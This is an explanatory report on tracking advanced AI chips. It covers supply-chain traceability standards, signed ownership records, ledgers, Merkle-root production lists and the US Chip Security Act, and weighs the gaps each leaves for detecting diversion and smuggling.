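An overseer could use these links to check where a board came from, if its current holder handed over the latest one. Finding out where a board went is harder, because a company writes its links when it creates a record, so they point only to earlier events. An overseer starting from R-200 could not follow the chain forward to Distributor L and Oslo. The draft suggests that some auditors may need wider search powers, but it leaves each industry group to decide who gets them.

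The draft also leaves open the form of an item's identifier, which can be a serial number or a batch number and has to be unique only within one industry group. A chain of records could therefore describe 500 accelerators as a single item, even if every hash is correct. A registry that used the framework would have to require a separate identifier for each unit.

Two of the missing event types matter particularly for chips. "Split" would cover cutting a wafer into dies, and "transfer" would include resale and movement across a border. The draft lists both as ideas for future work, along with returns, refurbishment and disposal. The basic chain ends when a buyer puts a product into operation, which for B-04 would be in Oslo, before the sale in June.

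### How far NIST has got

The framework is a finished specification, but companies don't yet have a tested public system to copy. The final report's abstract describes an open-source Python implementation released alongside the report. But according to NIST's release announcement, *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, the software was still under final review, and NIST would publish the code once it was approved. The project page for NIST's *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* also describes the laboratory implementation as forthcoming.

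NIST intends that implementation for investigating, in a controlled setting, how industries could share data. A successful laboratory test would show that the software works, but not that a foundry in Taiwan, a distributor in Singapore and a cloud provider in Norway would agree to use it.

### Signed lists of a computer's parts

A server buyer may care more about whether somebody changed the parts on the way than about each shipment. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security standards, has a format for this called a platform certificate. The server's maker lists the components it installed, with details such as manufacturer, model and serial number, then signs the list. The certificate also refers to the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a secret key.

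When the server arrives, the buyer's software checks the signature and has the TPM prove that it holds the right key. It then reads the identities of the installed components and compares them with the signed list. The buyer can repeat this comparison later. The TPM check prevents a certificate copied from another server from being accepted. A non-working replica, like those in the Super Micro case, would fail the check because it has no TPM.

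NIST worked with technology companies to build an example system meant to let buyers verify that a computer's internal components are genuine and that nobody altered them during manufacturing or distribution. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) documents the project. An earlier NIST draft lists a Dell PowerEdge R650 server and Dell's Secured Component Verification among the contributions. Participants also came from the US National Security Agency, the security company RSA and the drive maker Seagate.

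A comparison of components can detect a substitution only if the new part reports something different from the old one. For a server whose certificate lists its accelerators by serial number, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Change after the server leaves the factory | What the comparison finds |
|---|---|
| Someone removes an accelerator | A missing component |
| Someone installs a cheaper model | A different model, if the board reports its model truthfully |
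| Someone exchanges a board for another of the same model | A different serial number |
| Someone installs a board that reports the old board's serial number | No difference |
| Someone replaces a voltage regulator that has no electronic ID | No difference |
| Someone ships the whole server to another country | No difference |

Serial numbers are optional in the certificate format, and if the maker listed only the models, the buyer would also not notice if one H100 were swapped for another. The copied serial number in the fourth row would pass because ordinary components report their identities without proving them. An accelerator that can sign a challenge with its own key, as Nvidia's newer ones can, allows a stronger check, but only if the buyer's software requests it.

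Lawful repairs cause mismatches too, so the Trusted Computing Group's format provides for an additional certificate that lists the changes. A party the buyer trusts has to sign it. A registry could use this certificate as a repair record, as long as it also recorded what happened to the board that was removed.

Intel developed a comparable service, Transparent Supply Chain, to give buyers signed information about a computer's parts, along with software to check that information. Services like Intel's and Dell's fit everyday purchasing better than NIST's linked records, because a buyer can get the list from one company without the cooperation of the whole supply chain. However, the buyer then depends on that company, which may end the service while the computers are still in use, so a registry would need to keep its own copies of the signed lists.

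### Signing each handover

A platform certificate describes a computer but not its successive owners. To record the owners, each holder can sign a chip's ID when passing the chip on. *End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling* (Zhang and Guin, 2020) applies traceability to old chips that dealers sell as new.

B-04 changes hands three times. With signed handovers and honest companies, its history would look like this:

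1. In February the maker signs a statement that it is transferring B-04 to Distributor L. L checks the chip and signs for it.
2. In March L signs a transfer to the Oslo data centre and includes a hash of the February entry. The data centre signs for the chip.
3. In June the data centre signs a transfer to a company abroad and includes a hash of the March entry. The company signs for the chip.

An official who reads the June entry can see the current holder and check every signature back to the maker. The signatures use the same kind of key pair as Nvidia's attestation, so the official can verify them but not forge them.

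Things go differently when somebody is dishonest:

| What happens | What the official sees |
|---|---|
| L claims to have sent B-04 to Oslo but sells it elsewhere | A transfer that Oslo never confirmed |
| A thief sells B-04 | No transfer signed by the last recorded holder |
| A dealer takes B-04 from a scrapped board and sells it as new | No transfer to the dealer, or a history that shows the chip is used |
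| Oslo sells B-04 in June and signs nothing | A valid history that ends in Oslo |
| L and a shell company in Oslo both sign for a delivery that never took place | A valid history that ends in Oslo |

The method suits detecting counterfeits because, as in the first three cases, a buyer who wants a genuine new chip will ask for its history and can refuse the chip if a signature is missing. In the last two cases, the buyer wants a chip that the rules bar it from having. It has no reason to insist on a signature, so a missing one goes unreported.

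An overseer may find silence the easier of these to deal with. The Oslo data centre is still officially responsible for B-04, and an inspector who asks to see the chip in July will find that it has gone. If the official record also names a shell company that no longer exists, the inspector may have nobody to ask about the chip.

### What a shared ledger adds

Signatures alone do not prevent Distributor L from transferring the same ID twice. L could sign B-04 over to the Oslo buyer, then put the same ID on a clone and sign that over to a buyer in Toronto. Each buyer would have a valid chain of signatures back to the maker. But if both checked the same ledger, the Toronto buyer would see that L had already transferred B-04.

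Cui, Dixon and colleagues at Auburn University in Alabama implemented a ledger of this kind for tracing electronic parts without damaging them, described in *A Blockchain-Based Framework for Supply Chain Provenance*. *Blockchain-based Framework for Securing Integrated Circuits in the Supply Chain*, a related poster by Dixon, Cui and Guin, requires both a transfer and a confirmation before ownership changes. This guards against mistakes as well as fraud, since a clerk who typed the wrong buyer's name would get no confirmation.

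Their design accepts no devices from brokers or independent distributors outside the group. This prevents outsiders from registering a fake and giving it a seemingly legitimate history. But it also excludes many of the obsolete parts that defence contractors buy from these sellers because no authorised seller has them. AI accelerators are newer, so a registry could avoid most of this problem for future production by recording them at the factory. It would still need another way to add the accelerators already in use.

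These are research prototypes. A working national or international ledger would also need agreement on who may join, who pays and who corrects mistakes, questions that are harder to settle in a laboratory.

Nobody can secretly change a ledger's entries, although this alone does not make provenance secure. If Distributor L recorded a sale to Oslo in March, it could not replace "Oslo" with "Toronto" when an investigator called in July, because the other members would have copies of the original entry.

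But the ledger cannot establish that the chip went to Oslo. If L and the shell company both signed a false delivery, every member would preserve the false record. Pease and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in NIST's framework, which depends on the integrity of the companies that contribute records. They also assume that somebody has reliably attached each identifier to the right product. A broker can use a hair dryer to remove a label and put it on a different product, without changing the ledger.

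Even if Super Micro had used a shared ledger, the buyer that allegedly posed as the servers' end user could have confirmed each delivery with a valid signature, and the servers could still have gone on to China. An inspector would have had to compare the ledger entries with the physical servers to detect the deception.

A permanent false entry has some value to investigators because it shows who signed, when, and what they claimed, and the signers cannot easily deny it later. This could help a prosecutor and might deter a company that expects to stay in business, but it is less likely to deter a shell company set up for a single order.

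### Who is behind a signature?

Anyone can create a pair of keys and claim to be Distributor L, so the Oslo data centre has to know that the key belongs to L before it accepts a signature as L's. Two SEMI standards assign this kind of checking to outside bodies.

SEMI T21 covers digital certificates that identify organisations in the supply chain. A certificate service body verifies an organisation's identity, then issues a certificate linking the organisation to its key. SEMI T22 covers traceability through authentication service bodies, which buyers can ask about a product. It also covers companies that authenticate their own products. A manufacturer is often the best source of information on its own chips, but a buyer who relies on its answer has no independent confirmation.

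A certificate would let Oslo distinguish L from a stranger using L's name, but Oslo still wouldn't know whether L is honest. A shell company with proper registration papers could obtain a certificate under its true name, because the certificate service body checks a company's identity, not where it plans to send its accelerators.

T21 and T22 are voluntary, like SEMI's other traceability standards. A government that based a registry on them would have to choose which certificate service bodies to accept, and other governments might not accept the same ones.

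The registry would also need a rule for certificates that are no longer valid. Suppose a certificate service body withdraws L's certificate in May after discovering that someone has stolen L's key. The February and March handovers may still be genuine, but the thief could now sign new ones and date them to March. To tell the genuine entries from the forged ones, the registry would need proof of when each entry arrived, based on a clock that neither L nor the thief controls.

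## What do proposals for an AI chip registry take from existing systems, and what would they add?

Most people who propose an AI chip registry plan to use the identifiers that chips already have. They would add a list of current owners and a legal duty to keep it up to date. Chip companies have had little reason to create such a list themselves.

### Starting from the maker's numbers

An article in the magazine Asterisk describes a simple registry. Its author, who worked at the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, notes that manufacturers already tag advanced AI chips with unique numbers. The registry would list each number with the chip's owner. Its keeper would update the entry whenever the chip changed owners, and record damaged and retired chips. The author considers a government agency the most plausible keeper, but suggests that an international agency, an industry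 association or an independent watchdog could also run the registry.

The registry would support stricter rules later. Once regulators knew who had large numbers of chips, they could require those owners to register big training runs in advance. Under a method from Yonadav Shavit, a PhD researcher at Harvard, chips would occasionally save snapshots of their calculations, which regulators could use to check that a training run matched its registration. An operator could evade this check by using chips that regulators did not know about, so the registry has to come first.

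nacicankaya notes that a reliable production total would be enough to show how many chips are missing. Officials also need individual IDs and sales records to find out which chips are missing and who last had them.

The proposals rest on several assumptions about the chip industry, and existing practice supports some of them better than others:

| Assumption | Documented practice |
|---|---|
| Every AI chip has a unique number | Nvidia says this of the UUID that its software reports. Its processors very likely have die IDs too, but Nvidia does not publish them. |
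| The number is hard to remove | This is true of fuses in the die, but not of serial-number stickers. |
| Few factories make these chips, so they are easy to count | Each factory can count its own dies, but the records are private and some of the factories are in China. |
| Sellers and owners can report transfers | Makers know their first buyers. Later sales often go unrecorded, and the US Defense Department struggles to track even its own property when contractors hold it. |

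*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a register would take under a year. That seems optimistic for anything more than a first list of declared chips, since the Chip Security Act, now before the US Congress, would give officials a year just to write the rules for checking exported chips.

The Asterisk article also compares a chip registry to registers of cars, company shares and nuclear material. Registers of cars and shares are easier to enforce than a chip registry would be. A driver needs number plates to use a public road, where the police can see them, and a share is an entry in a company's books, so nobody can sell one without changing the books. An unregistered accelerator works as well as a registered one and can run out of sight in a private building. Nuclear material is a closer match, and its inspectors have to visit sites. A chip registry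 would need similar visits or some benefit that only registered chips receive. For example, manufacturers could refuse to repair unregistered boards, which would at least make smuggled ones harder to keep running.

### A fingerprint of the production list

nacicankaya's own proposal deals with a narrower problem, which is how to stop somebody from quietly changing the production list. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometre manufacturing process. An insider who can photograph secret documents, nacicankaya argues, might also be able to edit production records to help smugglers.

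TSMC could guard against this by publishing a hash of its whole list of chip IDs, while keeping the list secret. The hash would be the root of a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one is left.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simplified one. Four chips have the IDs 12, 47, 58 and 83. The simplified hash combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits.

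| Numbers to combine | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 47 | 36 + 329 = 365 | 65 |
| 58 and 83 | 174 + 581 = 755 | 55 |
| 65 and 55 | 195 + 385 = 580 | 80 |

TSMC publishes the root, 80. A year later smugglers bribe an employee to delete chip 58 from the database. Chip 83 now has no partner, so it moves up a level unchanged and combines with 65. The result is 195 + 581 = 776, which gives a root of 76. When TSMC gives its list to an investigator, the investigator calculates 76 instead of 80 and knows that someone has changed the list. The mismatch does not show which entry has changed, so TSMC would still need a backup copy to restore the list.

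The tree also lets TSMC prove that a chip is on the list without handing over the rest. If an inspector finds chip 58 in a data centre, TSMC supplies only the two numbers needed for the calculation, 83 and 65. The inspector combines 58 with 83 to get 55, then 65 with 55 to get 80. In a real tree, the inspector would see a hash of the neighbouring ID, not the ID itself. Each proof for a list of a million chips would need only about 20 such hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of branches.

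It would be easy to construct a false list that also gives 80 under the toy rule, but not with real hashes.

The root protects the list only after TSMC has published it:

| What happens | Published root | Root from TSMC's list | What an investigator can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes chip 58 later | 80 | 76 | Someone has changed the list |
| TSMC leaves a fifth chip, 91, off the list from the start | 80 | 80 | Nothing |
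| Samsung makes an AI chip for the same customer | 80 | 80 | Nothing |
| Smugglers take chip 58 to another country | 80 | 80 | Nothing |

nacicankaya considers the omission of chips from the start and calls it a somewhat contrived threat. TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much interest in them, and hide this from outsiders and potential whistleblowers. This is a fair reply for chips that TSMC has already made, and a good reason to publish a root soon. It is less convincing for future production, because once a registry matters, somebody will have a motive to leave dies off it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by comparing the list with other records, such as the number of blank wafers the factory bought.

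Certificate Transparency, a system of logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used the same method, Merkle trees, to record more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, and Google's Chrome browser now requires it. But those logs are public, so a website's owner can search them for a certificate that should not exist, whereas outsiders would have to wait for an authorised inspector to check a secret list.

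TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without revealing the batch's size. It should also publish a proof that each new tree still contains the old one, which Certificate Transparency logs can already produce. Otherwise an insider could remove an old entry while adding new ones, and nobody would notice until an investigator compared the list with an earlier root.

Changing the ID in the chip instead would be difficult. According to nacicankaya, a forger would need a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rebuild microscopic circuits, to reconnect a broken fuse. The machine works only on a bare die, so the forger would have to remove the chip's package and then repackage it. A laboratory might detect the repackaging. One suggested method is to look for traces of the acid used to remove the package, but nacicankaya found no published work that demonstrates it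 for this purpose.

### Does TSMC have the list?

The proposal depends on nacicankaya's inference that TSMC has a complete list of chip IDs, which the company has not confirmed. If a testing contractor or the chip's designer holds the test log instead, TSMC might know how many wafers it processed but not have all the IDs.

Nvidia could publish a similar root for its own products, calculated from each accelerator's UUID and board serial number, which are easier for inspectors to read than a die ID. But this would mean trusting the company that sells the chips, and nacicankaya prefers TSMC partly because neither the United States nor China controls it. If both companies published a root, an inspector with access to both lists could look for dies that never became an Nvidia product.

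### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the US bill closest to a registry. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025. Its main purpose is to detect illegal diversion of AI chips after export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) describes it as requiring the Commerce Department to establish "chip security mechanisms" for exported chips.

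A detailed version of the text is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
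- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another that the department trusts, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- "ping-based" location checks by a trusted server;
- another method that demonstrates with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Oslo gets a correct reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Beijing, about 7,000 kilometres from Oslo, would need at least 70 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby. The server also has to identify which chip is answering, so this method needs a list of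 chip IDs and their keys, probably kept by the chip's designer. An audit that only counted boxes wouldn't need such a list.

The June text does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or a remote kill switch. Officials would probably have to rely on the keys and identifiers that accelerators already contain. The text also covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, so it would leave out gaming cards.

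Successive versions have become less strict. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman compares the text that the committee passed in March 2026 with the original, and notes that most of the deadlines grew longer. The original Senate bill, published by the U.S. Congress, also required exporters with a licence to report credible signs of diversion. Huizenga's June text makes this kind of reporting optional:

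| Version | Deadline to require security mechanisms | Reports of possible diversion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Licence holders must report |
| August 2025 draft | 1 year | Licence holders must report |
| March 2026 committee text | 1 year | The department's rule must include a duty to report |
| June 2026 amendment | 1 year | The department's rule may include a duty to report |

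Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the text supports her main criticisms. She objects that the audits are "periodic" and need not be random, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. The Super Micro case suggests this is a serious weakness. She also calculates that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

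### Would it create a list of chips?

Under Huizenga's June amendment, the Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a list of chips, recording the location and current end-user of each covered product. The department could also require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing an exported product to supply the information for that list. Rehman argues that the list should be compulsory because it could later help to verify an international treaty.

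The drafters seem to have been unsure what record they were requiring. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a draft from August 2025, included a question in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The question was gone by June 2026, but the amendment still did not specify an identifier. A covered product can be a chip or a whole computer, so the department could make a single entry for a server with eight accelerators. The defence item registry has the same weakness. A separate entry for each accelerator, with its UUID and board serial number, would avoid this.

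The June text also says that nothing in it directs the department to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. If a manufacturer sold 60,000 accelerators there and 40,000 abroad, the record might cover only the 40,000 sold abroad. It would then omit accelerators that smugglers bought from a US dealer and shipped out under false labels, as the group with the New Jersey warehouse allegedly did.

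The text does not direct the department to apply the security mechanisms to foundries that only manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC. But the power to request information covers anyone involved in manufacturing, so officials could apparently still ask TSMC for production data on exported products.

A separate Commerce Department rule already affects foundries more directly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that since November 2026 foundries and assembly houses have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". The rule gives officials a reason to ask factories whose chips they are making, but not a list of the individual chips.

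### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 3 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it 42–0 on 26 March, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In July, sources expected the Senate to add the Act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version included it.

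The House and Senate still have to agree on a final defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) report that lawmakers were circulating revised language for several chip bills, and that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. The final text could therefore differ from Huizenga's June amendment on the points that matter most to a registry.

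On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His estimate was not for this Act in particular.

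### Industry's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

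Nvidia's later actions are stronger evidence than a remembered conversation. It has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, so "infeasible" is hard to defend for cooperative customers with recent chips. "Untested" is still reasonable, because Nvidia has not shown publicly that the system works against an operator who is trying to deceive it.

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares AI chip rules to a measure he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and he expects buyers of AI chips to do something similar if chip rules become too burdensome. He cites Huawei, which he says shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

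The satellite case is a real warning about export rules, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence against a registry because they come from China, where Nvidia's data-centre sales were already close to zero in August, according to The Standard. They show little about whether a cloud provider in Oslo would give up Nvidia chips to avoid reporting their serial numbers. The June text also lets the Commerce Department waive the Act's requirements if they unduly harm US competitiveness, but only after explaining why to Congress.

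### Cost

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the Chip Security Act to cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Its estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, each costing an average of $240,000 a year. They would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention any staff to inspect data centres or run a registry.

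The office also expects that companies could easily supply the information the department requested, because they would already have it. This supports the idea that a registry could start from existing records. But the office's estimate of private costs covers only companies that do not need an export licence. It does not count licence conditions as a new mandate, so the estimate leaves out what Nvidia and other exporters might spend on security mechanisms.

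A registry should be cheap compared with the chips. The A100 and H100 cost $10,000 to $40,000 each, according to the Asterisk article. If registering and occasionally checking an accelerator cost $100, that would add 0.25% to 1% to its price. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the real cost, which would depend mostly on how often inspectors visited.

### Confidential yield data

A full production list would reveal how many dies fail on each wafer, a figure that foundries and their customers guard closely. nacicankaya responds that a published root reveals nothing sensitive, but this is true only if TSMC calculates it with some care, because chip IDs follow a pattern that outsiders may be able to guess.

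Suppose TSMC published a root for the working dies from a single wafer with 60 positions. A competitor who knew the lot number and the ID format could list all 60 possible IDs, then try leaving out different combinations until the root matched. If eight or fewer dies had failed, there would be only about three billion combinations, which a computer could try quickly. TSMC could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each ID before hashing it, and by publishing roots for much larger batches.

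Officials would still need to see some of the list to check it. nacicankaya suggests showing entries only to inspectors with security clearance. A foundry could also give them the IDs of working chips and the total number scrapped, without saying where on the wafer each failure was. This would protect the foundry's secrets but make it harder for inspectors to check that every missing die had been scrapped.

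### New security risks

A list of where the world's AI accelerators are would be valuable to thieves and hostile governments. Software that reports a chip's location could also give hackers a new way into a data centre. Huizenga's June text addresses these risks in general terms, requiring the Commerce Department to study whether improved mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities and to prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

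The registry's designers could limit the damage from a break-in by storing less. Each entry needs to include the data centre that holds a chip, but not the rack, and the largest data centres are hard to hide anyway. The designers could also keep the production list, the owners and the locations in separate databases, so that one break-in would not expose everything. This would make ordinary checks slower, but they do not need to be instant.

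### Chips already sold

A registry that started in 2027 would miss years of earlier sales unless somebody reconstructed the records. TSMC could publish a root for its old production lists, and Nvidia could supply the first buyer of each board. Some records of the steps in between may not last. An assembly house that followed Amkor's five-year retention policy for commercial customers could already have deleted its data on accelerators from early 2021.

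The Chip Security Act would only partly cover old chips. Its security requirements would apply when somebody exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so an accelerator sold in 2024 would not have to meet them if it stayed in the same building. The June text separately allows the Commerce Department to verify the owner and location of chips already exported. Officials could start by asking the first buyers what they still have and where the rest went. Some of those buyers will have closed and others will have reason to lie, but the gap should matter less each year as old accelerators wear out and new ones become much faster.

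### Chinese production

Lists from TSMC and Nvidia would not include the accelerators that Huawei designs and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes. The Asterisk author expected that the United States could set up such rules almost alone because American companies dominated the market, but Huawei's growth has weakened that assumption.

Outsiders would struggle even to estimate the number of Chinese chips. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that SMIC uses older equipment to make Huawei's AI processors, and that industry insiders put its yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. If 1,000 wafers held 60 dies each, a 40% yield would give 24,000 working dies, and an 80% yield 48,000. An analyst who knew how many wafers entered the factory but not the yield could be wrong by a factor of two.

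Whether a registry needs to include Huawei's chips depends on its purpose. US officials trying to stop Nvidia chips from reaching China do not need a list of Huawei's. An international agreement to limit computing power would need one, and China would have to provide the production records or let inspectors into its factories.
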